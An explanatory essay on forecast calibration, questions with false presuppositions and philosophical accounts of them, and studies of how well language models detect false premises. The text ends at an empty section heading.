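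Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Anna forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day. Ben says 60 percent on 40 days, and it rains on 24 of them. He says 10 percent on the other 60 days, and it rains on 6 of them. Carla says 80 percent on the same 40 days and 0 percent on the rest.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
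| Ben | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Carla | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.022 | 0.172 |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are much more useful. Carla is badly calibrated but still does better than Anna. Carla's forecasts pass the simple test of usefulness in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), which is that resolution should be larger than calibration error, while Anna's fail it.

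Carla's fault is also easy to repair. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast. Carla's 80 percent forecasts would move towards 60 percent and her 0 percent forecasts towards 10, until they nearly matched Ben's. Anna's forecasts would stay at about 30 percent. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing experts by their Brier scores rather than by calibration alone.

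Anna's number still helps a visitor who doesn't know how often it rains there. Similarly, an AI system that answers every question about a congestion charge with the usual success rate of such charges might help a newcomer. But a traffic engineer who already knows that rate would learn nothing about the particular charge she asked about.

### Calibration without knowledge

Anna has to know how often it rains, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. They imagine a game in which an opponent chooses the weather to make the forecaster miscalibrated. If her method is deterministic, the opponent can win by making it rain whenever she gives a chance below 50 percent and keeping the day dry otherwise. But if she chooses her forecasts partly at random, she can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes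 to the actual frequencies in the long run, whatever weather the opponent chooses.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. In the proof, she plays a game against Nature, which chooses the weather, and she may use only a limited set of forecasts, such as 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent. Suppose first that she knows Nature's strategy, which may involve chance, but not how the chances will fall. Each day she could work out the probability of rain and round it to the nearest permitted forecast. Over a long run, it would rain on about 40 percent of the days when she said 40. So she has a good reply to every strategy Nature might use. By the minimax theorem, she must then also have a single randomised strategy that does well against all of them, and therefore against every possible sequence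 of weather.

Foster and Vohra also report a broader theorem by Sandroni. If a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts and almost always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it too. Some forecasters are still better than others, since Ben would beat Anna if both forecast the same days.

There is no reason to think language models use this trick, which requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. But the theorem implies that a forecaster can have a good calibration record while knowing nothing about the subject, so such a record alone cannot show that a system knows anything about the question it is answering.

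### Questions that never resolve

Someone who thinks an AI system should always give a number could accept all this and ask for good resolution as well as good calibration. They would still be assuming that the question has a true answer, that the reader knows what the number is based on, and that the reader uses it well.

The Brier score needs a true answer, because it compares each forecast with an outcome of 1 or 0. Suppose a test contains 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 100 of them rest on false presuppositions, such as whether a city's 2024 congestion charge cut traffic by more than 10 percent when the city had no charge. The graders leave these 100 questions out of the scores. One system pointed out the mistake in all 100, while another answered "70 percent" each time. If both systems gave the same perfectly calibrated answers to the other 900 questions, their scores are identical.

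As Foster and Vohra note, the calibration test uses only forecasts and outcomes, and a voided question has no outcome. A good record on the other 900 questions doesn't show whether the forecasts on these 100 are good, as with the rating in case A. A question about the year 2060 has no outcome yet either, but it may get one, and a probability given today can be a good one before then.

Voiding questions also removes any reason to report doubts about them. Suppose a system thinks it 99 percent likely that the city never had a charge, 0.6 percent likely that it had one that cut traffic by more than 10 percent, and 0.4 percent likely that it had one that didn't. Since a voided question costs nothing, the system's expected loss from reporting *q* is

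0.006(1 − *q*)² + 0.004*q*²

This is smallest when *q* is 0.6, so the system gets the best expected score by saying "60 percent", just as it would if it were certain that the charge existed. The best report stays the same whether the chance that the city had no charge is 10 percent or 99.99 percent, as long as the other two possibilities keep the same ratio. A strictly proper rule used this way rewards an honest answer on the assumption that the question is sound, but does not reward honesty about whether the question is sound.

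The graders could mark voided questions as "no" instead. The best report would then be 0.6 percent, but this is the probability that the city had a charge *and* that the charge worked. A reader who sees "0.6 percent" will probably conclude that the charge failed.

A better defense of always giving a number is that the system can give two, a 1 percent chance that the city had a charge and a 60 percent chance that, if it did, the charge cut traffic by more than 10 percent. Both numbers are honest, but the second is of little use to someone planning around a real charge. If the system is certain that the city had no charge, the only useful thing it can do is correct the mistake.

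### What the number rests on

A number from an AI system is evidence only for someone who has some idea of how the system arrived at it. Skyrms gives a condition for extending Good's theorem to cases where an agent expects to gain a new probability but no new fact. Her current credence in a claim, given that she will end up assigning it a probability of 0.7, must be 0.7. This means she has to trust the process that will change her mind. A reader who adopts an AI system's probability needs the same kind of trust in the system.

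Calibration alone does not protect a reader who lacks this knowledge. Suppose the manager of the delivery firm knows that 40 percent of congestion charges survive an election like this one, and that local news has raised her credence to 60 percent. She asks a perfectly calibrated AI system, which knows only the general rate and says 40 percent. If she takes this for an independent opinion and averages it with her own, she counts the general rate twice. Her credence falls to 50 percent, and the lease, which had an expected gain of £20,000 at 60 percent, no longer looks worth signing.

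The system could have prevented the mistake by adding one sentence to explain that its figure reflects only how often such charges survive. The mistake is therefore a reason to explain the number rather than withhold it.

### How people use stated probabilities

Good's agent makes the best possible use of what she learns. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) points out that such an agent's performance is an upper limit on what anyone could achieve with the same information. Real readers may gain much less from a forecast, or even make worse decisions because of it.

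An AI system's certainty affects people's confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence from 1 to 7. Their average was about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. The difference is small, but the AI's certainty affected their confidence more than whether its advice was correct.

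*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which seeing a model's confidence helped people judge how far to trust it, but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. In another study it describes, people did better when the model appeared more confident than it was. In the paper's own experiment, people's decisions improved when a calibrated model's probabilities were adjusted using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks. These findings count against the claim that a calibrated number is always the most useful one, but they support giving a different number rather than withholding one.

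*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) directly compares giving probabilities with leaving them out. 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first trained with the correct answers, then practised with predictions from an AI system that was right 94 percent of the time, and finally took a test without the AI. During practice, one group saw the system's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw a well-calibrated version, and a third saw only whether the system classed each cell as a blast.

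Only the first group became better calibrated. Its average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The group that saw well-calibrated probabilities improved no more than the group that saw none. One likely reason is that a well-calibrated system with 94 percent accuracy is nearly certain most of the time, which does little to make overconfident beginners less sure. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three groups, so the first group had probably learned mainly to be less sure in general. The experiment measured people's performance after the AI was removed, so it doesn't show that calibrated numbers are useless to people who have them when they decide.

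People can also learn to correct a system's numbers with enough practice. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged over 50 rounds whether an AI system had correctly named the most common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the only useful clue was the system's stated confidence. When the system was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55 percent in the first ten rounds to 87 percent in the last ten. When it was underconfident, their accuracy rose from 62 to 88 percent.

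Participants did worse when the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the system was probably wrong. Their accuracy still rose from 42 to 69 percent, but 44 percent of that group never really learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15 percent in the other groups. Li and Steyvers also estimate that, before any practice, participants took a stated confidence of 50 percent to mean that the system was right about 65 percent of the time. A figure of 50 percent meant as neutral may therefore come across as mildly confident.

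Participants in this experiment found out whether they were right after every round. The delivery firm will find out only once, after the election, and it can learn very little from one result about whether 40 percent was a good forecast. Someone who receives a probability about a charge that never existed will get no result to learn from.

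## Questions that presuppose something false

The first check is whether the question has a true answer. For example, a probability about a congestion charge that never existed can't turn out right or wrong. A question can be clear, grammatical and sincere and still fail this check, because the speaker can take something false for granted without stating it.

### Finding the presupposition

Belnap and Steel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define a direct answer as one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question". It doesn't have to be true. "By 5 percent" and "by 12 percent" are both direct answers to "How much did the charge reduce traffic?", though at most one is true. If the city never had a charge, no direct answer is true, and only a corrective answer, such as "There was no charge", is correct.

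*Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic* (Whitcomb and Millson, 2024) defines a question's presuppositions as whatever all of its direct answers entail. For example, the direct answers to "Is the present king of France bald?" are "he is bald" and "he is not bald." Both entail that France has a king, which it does not, so neither is true. An AI system can test a request for a number in the same way, by filling in a few numbers and checking what all the resulting statements entail.

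| Request | What any number would entail |
|---|---|
| "How much did the charge reduce traffic?" | The city had a charge |
| "Rate the improvement in air quality from 0 to 10." | Air quality did not get worse |
| "How likely is the city to suspend the charge again?" | The city has suspended it before |
| "Divide 100 percent between the charge and the new tram line as causes of the fall in traffic." | Traffic fell, and nothing else contributed |

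In each of the first three requests, a single word or phrase introduces the presupposition: "the charge", "improvement", "again". Whether zero is a good answer can depend on whether the presupposition is true. Willard-Kyle, in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, reports an observation by the semanticists Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof that "nobody" is a good, though disappointing, answer to "Who is coming with me?", but in reply to "Who committed the murder?" it rejects the question. Similarly, "not at all" is a good answer to the question about traffic if the city had a charge and traffic stayed the same, but a bad answer if there was no charge.

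The last request in the table leaves out possibilities. Willard-Kyle, Millson and Whitcomb call such questions neglectful in *Evoked Questions and Inquiring Attitudes*. In their example, Willow has to read *Frankenstein*, *Ulysses* or *Beloved* for a class. Xander has no idea which she will choose, but wonders whether it will be *Frankenstein* or *Ulysses*. If he asked for two percentages that add up to 100, a system that assigned each of the three books a one-in-three chance would have to answer 50 and 50.

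Presuppositions can also rest on other presuppositions. The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood discussed the question "Have you left off beating your wife?" According to notes on nLab, a collaborative wiki, the question presupposes a habit of beating, which in turn presupposes a wife. A correction should address the earliest presupposition that is false. If the city never had a congestion charge, then "the city has never suspended its charge" is a poor reply to the third request, because it still suggests that there is a charge.

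Sometimes a related question does have an answer. Falbo's *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused* gives the example "Is Toronto in Italy, or in France?" The reply "Neither! Toronto is in Canada" completely answers "Where is Toronto?", though it does not answer the original question. Someone who asks how likely a city is to suspend its charge again, when it has never suspended it, may be just as happy with the probability that it will suspend the charge at all.

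### Questions that "do not arise"

Twentieth-century philosophers often said that a question with a failed presupposition "does not arise". Willard-Kyle and colleagues think these philosophers were all describing the same phenomenon in different ways. Peter Strawson and Peter Geach said it of questions about things that don't exist, such as "Is phlogiston dangerous?" (Early chemists thought burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston.) Collingwood held that a question does not arise when the people who would ask it are not making its presuppositions, while Wilfrid Sellars held that it does not arise when one of its presuppositions is false.

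Suppose a user asks for a figure about her city's congestion charge in 2024, and she sincerely but wrongly believes the city had one. Her question arises in Collingwood's sense, because she makes the presupposition, but not in Sellars's, because the presupposition is false. A system deciding whether to give a number should follow Sellars, since her belief doesn't make any figure true.

In passages from his *Autobiography* that nLab reproduces, Collingwood also argues that when people call a statement true, they mean that it is the right answer to a particular question and that the question arises. He concludes that truth does not belong to statements taken singly. This is hard to deny for "70 percent", which is neither true nor false until somebody says what it is the probability of, though it is debatable for a full sentence such as "grass is green".

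Strawson's account of presupposition came out of a dispute with Bertrand Russell, which Cohen's lecture handout *Strawson* (2008) describes. On Russell's theory, "The king of France is bald" entails that there is a king of France. There isn't one, so the sentence is false. On Strawson's theory, the sentence presupposes that there is a king, and without one it is neither true nor false, because the speaker has failed to pick out anyone the remark could be right or wrong about.

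Cohen regards these gaps between true and false as the main weakness of Strawson's theory. If a sentence is meaningful, its meaning should determine when it is true, so Strawson has to explain why it sometimes has no truth value. But a system can decide whether to correct a question without settling this dispute. Even if Russell is right that "the charge cut traffic" is false when there was no charge, a user who hears "no, it didn't" will think the city had a charge that didn't reduce traffic.

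J. L. Austin preferred to call such utterances void, like a contract signed by someone with no authority to sign it.

### Rejecting a question and suspending on it

A person should suspend judgment on a question when it may have a true answer but she can't tell what it is, and reject the question when it has no true answer. Neither response gives the asker a number, so the two are easy to confuse.

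Falbo describes a baker, Duff, who wants to know the exact weight of the first loaf of bread ever baked. No record of it exists, and archaeologists cannot help him. If there was a first loaf, it weighed something, so the question is sound and Duff should suspend judgment. A question about the effect of a charge that never existed is different, because there is no figure to find, even with better records.

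In *Ignorance, soundness, and norms of inquiry*, Willard-Kyle (2024) argues that people can be ignorant only of the answers to sound questions, meaning questions that have a true answer. He doesn't know whether England or France is closer to Middle-earth, the setting of Tolkien's novels, but he isn't ignorant of the answer, because there isn't one. Similarly, although nobody knows that the earth is flat, nobody is ignorant of it, because it isn't true. He adds that not knowing is not in itself a reason to inquire. He doesn't know whether Lincoln or Hamilton was the first US president, since neither was, and he has no need to remedy that.

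If this is right, "I don't know how much the charge reduced traffic" is a misleading reply from a system that knows there was no charge. It suggests that a figure exists and the system lacks it, so a user could reasonably go and ask someone else.

Often, though, a system does not know whether the question has a true answer. In that case it can still give the probability that the city had a charge, but it should not reject the question or treat it as an ordinary open one.

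### Inquiring without knowing that there is an answer

Philosophers disagree about what a person in this position may do. Willard-Kyle argues that one ought to inquire into a question only if one knows that it has a true, complete and direct answer. By "inquire" he means wondering about the question, with or without looking for evidence. He limits the rule to unconditional questions, so it doesn't cover "If the city had a charge, how much did it reduce traffic?"

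Willard-Kyle gives three arguments. The first begins with questions such as "Why does the sun set in the east?", which nobody should wonder about. A weaker rule, which Friedman accepts, would forbid only questions that a person *knows* to have no true answer. Willard-Kyle finds this odd, because it implies that someone could be doing nothing wrong until she found out exactly what she was doing. He then imagines a person who has forgotten which of the four inner planets is the largest. She should not wonder whether it is Earth or Mars, since for all she knows it is Venus. The largest is in fact Earth, so her question has a true answer, and the problem must be that she doesn't know it has one.

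The second argument is that sentences like "I don't know whether there is a party, but when is the party?" sound absurd. The third is that people can show off by asking questions, which would be hard if asking required only ignorance. For example, a history buff who asks a tour guide whether "during Grover Cleveland's presidency" means the first term or the second shows that he knows Cleveland had two.

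Willard-Kyle would accept a somewhat weaker standard, such as justified belief, but not mere true belief, because someone could correctly guess that the largest inner planet is Earth or Mars.

Falbo thinks all such rules are too strict. In her main example, Leslie is badly allergic to kombucha. She smells vinegar coming from her housemate Victoria's room, and a reliable friend tells her that Victoria is brewing kombucha. Leslie asks Victoria why she is brewing it, and Victoria replies that she isn't and that she used vinegar on a wine stain. In another example, Jade arrives in an unfamiliar city and asks a stranger where the local coffee shop is. The stranger tells her that the city banned coffee years ago. Both questions have false presuppositions, but both women end up better informed.

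A defender of Willard-Kyle's rule can say that Leslie and Jade broke it but had a good excuse, since each thought she knew that her question had an answer. Falbo replies that some people have no such excuse and are still right to ask. For example, Tyra sees finger-sized bruises on her best friend's arms and suspects the friend's boyfriend. She asks, "How long has he been doing this to you?" She is requesting a quantity, and she is well aware that she doesn't know whether the question's presupposition is true. She asks it this way because a blunt question about abuse would make her friend withdraw.

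Falbo proposes a more lenient rule, under which inquiry into a question is impermissible if it is rational to be sure that inquiring will bring no epistemic improvement on that question. Improvement includes discovering that one was mistaken. The rule still excludes Duff's inquiry once he realises that there is nothing to find.

In *Rules for the Inquiring Mind*, Rosa takes a position between the two. He rejects the requirement to know that a question has a true answer, but keeps a rule against inquiring into questions with false presuppositions, even if the inquirer couldn't have known they were false. He also thinks people shouldn't inquire into questions whose answers they cannot know. Since he accepts that breaking his rules sometimes helps an inquirer, he may disagree with Falbo less about what Jade should do than about how to describe it.

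Suppose a system puts the chance that the city had a charge at 20 percent. On Willard-Kyle's view, it should find out whether there was a charge before investigating how much the charge reduced traffic. Willard-Kyle and colleagues list many variants of this requirement, including one that only requires a person's information to make it probable that the question has a true answer. At 20 percent, the system fails that variant too. On Falbo's view, the system may start searching for the charge's effect on traffic straight away, because the search may well turn up the council's decision to drop the plan.

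Falbo seems right about searching. A search for the effects of the charge is about as likely to reveal the truth as a search for the charge itself, and being wrong for a few seconds does no harm. But her rule is about inquiring, and a system that gives a number is answering. Leslie and Jade learned something only because Victoria and the stranger refused to accept what their questions presupposed. If the stranger had sent Jade to the corner of Fifth and Main, her question would have done her no good. So if people are freer to ask questions with false presuppositions, they depend more on whoever answers to correct them.

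For answers, a standard closer to Willard-Kyle's makes sense, with one exception that Falbo's examples illustrate. A false presupposition is a reason to withhold a number only if the number would no longer hold once the presupposition was corrected. In one of Falbo's examples, Randy meets Thomas at a dog park and asks, "What's your dog's name?" Thomas says "Porco" without mentioning that the dog belongs to his roommate. The presupposition is false, but Randy only wants to know what to call the dog. Similarly, if someone asks how much the mayor's congestion charge reduced traffic, but the council introduced the charge over the mayor's objections, the system can give the figure and mention the mistake in passing.

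### One question and several probabilities

In case A, the city council debated a charge and dropped it. Suppose the system does not yet know this. It has seen some ambiguous news reports and puts the probability that the charge existed at 0.2, and the probability that it cut traffic, if it existed, at 0.7. A user asks, "How likely is it that the 2024 congestion charge cut traffic?"

| Possibility | Probability | True answer to "Did the charge cut traffic?" |
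|---|---|---|
| The charge existed and cut traffic | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | Yes |
| The charge existed and did not cut traffic | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | No |
| The charge did not exist | 0.80 | Neither |

The two direct answers have a combined probability of only 0.20. The remaining 0.80 belongs to the corrective answer.

The system could defend answering "14 percent", the probability that the city had a charge and that it cut traffic. It could equally defend "70 percent", the probability that the charge cut traffic if there was one. A perfectly calibrated system could give either figure from the same beliefs. The user's wording does not settle which probability she meant, because she assumes the charge existed, and if she were right, the two would be equal.

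In general, the first figure is the second multiplied by the probability that the presupposition is true:

P(existed and cut traffic) = P(existed) × P(cut traffic, given that it existed)

If the probability of existence were 0.99, the two figures would be 69 and 70 percent, and it would hardly matter which the system gave, but at 0.2 one is five times the other.

Neither number is safe to give on its own. A user who sees "14 percent" will probably conclude that the charge failed, when the system estimates that a charge would more likely than not have worked. Seeing "70 percent" will probably lead the user to conclude that the city had a charge, when the system estimates that it probably didn't.

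Russell's and Strawson's theories differ on how to treat the 80 percent chance that there was no charge. On Russell's theory, "the charge cut traffic" is false if there was no charge, so it has a 14 percent chance of being true and an 86 percent chance of being false. On Strawson's, it is neither true nor false if there was no charge, so it has a 14 percent chance of being true, a 6 percent chance of being false and an 80 percent chance of being neither. The theories therefore differ on whether subtracting the 14 percent from 100 gives the probability that the charge failed to cut traffic. For the user's purposes it doesn't, because the system gives only a 6 percent chance that there was a charge and it failed.

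Estimates and ratings have the same problem. Suppose the charge cut traffic by 12 percent if it worked and had no effect otherwise. If the city had a charge, the expected reduction is 0.7 × 12, or 8.4 percent, which is a rating of about 4 on a scale with one point for every two percent. Averaging over all three rows of the table, with no charge counted as a reduction of zero, gives 0.14 × 12, or about 1.7 percent, and a rating of about 1. The 1.7 percent is a legitimate estimate of how much less traffic the city had because of a charge, and it might be useful to someone forecasting road repairs. The rating of 1 is not legitimate, because it describes a weak charge, which is not among the possibilities in the table. Those are a charge that worked well, a charge that did nothing, and, most likely, no charge.

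### Called-off bets

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who defined probabilities by the prices at which a person would bet, had a way to give the 70 percent a precise meaning. A *called-off bet* stands only if some condition is met. Otherwise the bookmaker returns the stake.

Imagine a ticket that pays £1 if the charge cut traffic and nothing if the charge existed and didn't cut traffic. If there was no charge, the buyer gets her money back. At a price of *q* pounds, her expected gain is

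0.14(1 − *q*) + 0.06(−*q*) + 0.80 × 0 = 0.14 − 0.20*q*

This is zero when *q* is 0.7, so 70p is the fair price. An ordinary ticket pays £1 if there was a charge that cut traffic and nothing otherwise. Its fair price is 14p.

A person who accepts the probabilities in the table must also accept 70p as the price of the called-off bet, because she can build that bet out of two ordinary ones. She pays 14p for a ticket worth £1 if there was a charge that cut traffic, and 56p for a ticket worth 70p if there was no charge, which comes to 70p in total. If there was no charge, she gets her 70p back. If there was a charge, she gets £1 if it cut traffic and nothing if it didn't.

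By its own probabilities, a system that mixed up the two prices would lose about 11p on average if it sold the called-off ticket for 14p, and 56p if it paid 70p for the ordinary ticket. If the system gives only a percentage, the reader can't tell which ticket's price it is.

When graders of forecasting tests leave questions with false presuppositions out of the scores, they are in effect calling off a bet. A system therefore gets its best expected score by reporting the figure conditional on the presupposition being true, however unlikely that is.

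De Finetti extended the idea from bets to statements. On his account, a conditional such as "if the city had a charge, it cut traffic" is true if there was a charge that cut traffic, false if there was a charge that didn't, and void if there was no charge. Its probability is the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is either true or false, which here is 0.14/0.20, or 0.7. The void case matches Strawson's gap and Austin's void contract, but De Finetti adds a rule for calculating a probability.

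The most familiar two-valued alternative does much worse. In elementary logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. "If the city had a charge, it cut traffic" would then have a probability of 0.14 + 0.80, or 94 percent, and "if the city had a charge, it did *not* cut traffic" would have a probability of 86 percent. Both are high only because there was probably no charge, so a system that reported either would badly mislead the user.

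The three-valued account has trouble with more complicated statements, such as "if the city had a charge, traffic fell, and if it didn't, traffic rose". Whether or not the city had a charge, one half of this statement is void. De Finetti's rule for "and" gives the whole statement the worse of its two halves' values, with void ranking between true and false. The whole can therefore be false or void but never true, and its probability is zero as long as there is some chance that it is false, which is absurd if both halves are very likely. Single conditionals, which are all that most requests for a number need, don't have this problem, but it is a reason for a system with two conditional figures to state them separately.

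### When a conditional number is a good answer

The 70 percent is the better figure for someone who will find out whether the charge existed before she relies on the figure. A transport planner in another city, for example, might plan to phone the council before citing its charge as a precedent. If there was no charge, she will drop the example and lose nothing, as in a called-off bet. A journalist about to publish the headline "Congestion charge cuts traffic" needs the 14 percent, because the headline will run even if there was no charge. If the system doesn't know which of them is asking, it can give both the 20 percent and the 70 percent, and either person can work out the figure she needs.

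Willard-Kyle tentatively suggests that conditional questions can act as hedges. Normally a person who asks a question implies that she knows its presuppositions, and putting the presupposition after an "if" removes that implication. A conditional answer plausibly does the same. But "if" also tends to suggest that the condition might be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that answering "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" with "Ann is not coming" gets rid of the issue without resolving it in the way the speaker intended. Someone who knows that Ann isn't coming should say so, and it would be strange for her to reply instead that Bill is 70 percent likely to come if Ann does.

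As the condition becomes less likely, the conditional figure also becomes less relevant to the actual city. If the condition's probability is zero, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. A system that has found the council's decision can still use results from similar cities to estimate how much a charge *would have* reduced traffic. That question is sound and interesting for the council, but it is about a policy the city didn't adopt, so the system should make clear that it is answering a different question.

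A bare number does the most harm, and the history buff's question on the guided tour shows why. A tourist who had never heard of Cleveland's two terms would learn of them from the question, although the history buff never stated that there were two. A reader can learn about a congestion charge from an answer in the same way. Suppose that she is unsure whether her city had one, with a credence of 0.5. She expects the system to reply with a plain number 95 percent of the time if there was a charge, and 20 percent of the time if there wasn't, because it usually corrects such mistakes. When she gets a plain number, her credence that the charge existed should rise to

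(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83

The system's own credence is 0.2. It has made her much more confident of something it thinks is probably false, even though she made no mistake in her reasoning.

A system known for nearly always correcting false presuppositions misleads its users more when it misses one. If she thought that the system would produce a number whether or not there was a charge, her credence that there was one would stay at 0.5. If she thought that it missed only 5 percent of false presuppositions, her credence would rise to 0.95.

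## How well language models detect false presuppositions

Unless a system usually corrects false presuppositions, a reader cannot take a plain number as a sign that her question was sound. Some language models accept nearly every false presupposition, while others correct most of them without special instructions. The correction rate alone is a poor measure, because a system could correct every false presupposition by objecting to every question. How often a system objects to sound questions also matters, and many methods that raise the correction rate also increase these mistaken objections.

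### Going along with the question

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 1,084 requests for more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter "v" (none does). Models could reply "no response" if they could not answer, but GPT-4 still gave a list 39 percent of the time. Across all the models, this rate ranged from 33 to 99 percent.

GPT-4 did much better with 1,500 requests to describe a famous meeting between two people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. It accepted the false premise in almost none of them. Perhaps this is because knowing when two people lived is enough to rule out a meeting, whereas a model has to check the name of every continent to find that none contains a "v". All of these models are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

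Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, took the positions of four German parties on 38 issues from an official voting guide and wrote 882 questions that presuppose the opposite. One question was whether voters resented the far-right AfD's failure to support permanent border controls, which the party does support. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 38 percent of its replies, went along with it in 41 percent and was unclear in the rest. Two smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, rejected it in 21 and 10 percent of theirs.

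Lack of knowledge explains only part of this failure. The researchers also asked each model directly, six times, whether a party held a position. Even where GPT-4o got all six answers right, it consistently rejected the false presupposition in only about half of the corresponding loaded questions. It also seemed biased toward agreeing, since it answered 90 percent of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was "yes" but only 64 percent when it was "no".

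The same team tested more blatant mistakes in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025). Each question placed a politician at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o rejected 94 percent of the presuppositions when the politician was supposedly doing something unlikely there, such as a magic show, but only 74 percent when it was something ordinary, such as giving a speech. A question that wrongly assumes a city has a congestion charge, when the city debated one and then dropped it, is closer to the ordinary case.

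### Why a confidence threshold misses the problem

To examine the common practice of abstaining whenever confidence is low, Wagner tested whether confidence can reveal that a question has no answer, using five models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their number is a rough measure of its size.)

Each model received equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions from SelfAware, a benchmark whose unanswerable questions include philosophical ones. Wagner sorted the questions into those each model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and those with no definite answer. The models answered only 28 to 42 percent of the answerable questions correctly.

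Wagner calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. For comparison, Wagner also recorded the model's *internal state*, the numbers the network computes as it reads the question, before it writes anything. A simple classifier called a *probe* turned these numbers into a score for how answerable the question was.

The study measures how well each signal separates two groups using *AUROC*, the chance that the signal ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored 0.64 to 0.84 at separating correct answers from wrong ones, depending on the model. At separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, confidence scored only 0.54 to 0.67, while the probes scored 0.97 to 0.99.

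On a scale where 0 is average, the smallest model's confidence was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. By this measure, unanswerable questions look like questions the model finds hard. A strict threshold would block many answers of both kinds, but it could not distinguish questions that needed a correction from those that needed a better-informed system. The probe's averages for the same three groups were 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90, so it grouped wrong answers with correct ones. It still did so when Wagner trained it without any of the wrongly answered questions.

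The probes' near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because much of what the probes detected could have been the style of the question. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and use different vocabulary. A classifier given only which words each question contained, with no information from any model, reached 0.87.

Wagner's better test used 500 questions with false presuppositions and 500 without, all from CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE rest on a false presupposition. Because both kinds come from the same forum, wording is a much weaker clue to which questions have one.

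| Signal | AUROC on CREPE across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| Asking the model afterwards whether its answer is true | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the question has a false premise | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| The words in the question alone | 0.59 |
| Probes of the model's internal state | 0.69 to 0.78 |

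An AUROC close to 0.5 means that moving the threshold does not help. A threshold that blocks 30 percent of the answers to sound questions will also block roughly 30 percent of the answers to questions with false presuppositions. The models answered both kinds of question equally fluently, and explaining something that never happens can be as easy as explaining something that does.

Low confidence did reveal false presuppositions in one case. When Wagner asked the smallest model about countries with made-up names, low confidence identified them with an AUROC of 0.90, because the strange names lowered the model's confidence. A question about a real city's nonexistent congestion charge lacks this cue because it contains no strange name.

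Asking the models directly whether a question was sound helped only a little. One model with 7 billion parameters put the probability that a question was sound at 93 percent on average for sound questions and 84 percent for questions with false premises. The probes did better than any of the prompts, and a probe trained on SelfAware still reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so it had learned something besides SelfAware's vocabulary. But even with an AUROC of 0.78, a probe given a random sound question and a random question with a false premise ranks them in the wrong order more than a fifth of the time.

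### Two error budgets

Because confidence and answerability are separate signals, Wagner proposes a separate threshold for each, and the system answers only if both are met. Under the proposed limits, the system may answer at most 15 percent of unanswerable questions and must withhold at least 50 percent of the answers that would be wrong.

Wagner chose a pair of thresholds on one set of questions and tested them on a new set. With Llama-3.1-8B, the system answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions in the new set. At 95 percent confidence, its true rate of answering such questions is at most about 7 percent, which is within the first budget. It gave 3 of 18 wrong answers, which puts the upper limit for that rate at 38 percent, within the second budget.

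On a third set, the system gave 12 of the 16 correct answers. A confidence threshold that met the same budgets gave only 5, because it had to be very strict to keep out the unanswerable questions. Merging the two signals into one score gave 13, though a difference of one question is weak evidence that merging is better. Keeping the signals separate shows which threshold a question failed, and so whether the system should correct the question or say that it is unsure of the answer.

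With two thresholds, the method met both budgets only for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the larger one gave just 8 of 17 correct answers. The smallest models got so many questions wrong that even a budget of 50 percent was hard to meet.

Results on CREPE were worse. Wagner applied only the first budget there because the answers were too long to mark automatically as right or wrong. Four of the five models stayed within the limit of answering at most 15 percent of questions with false presuppositions, but to do so they had to decline most of the sound questions too. On new questions, they answered only 9 to 25 percent of the sound ones.

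### Telling the model to check

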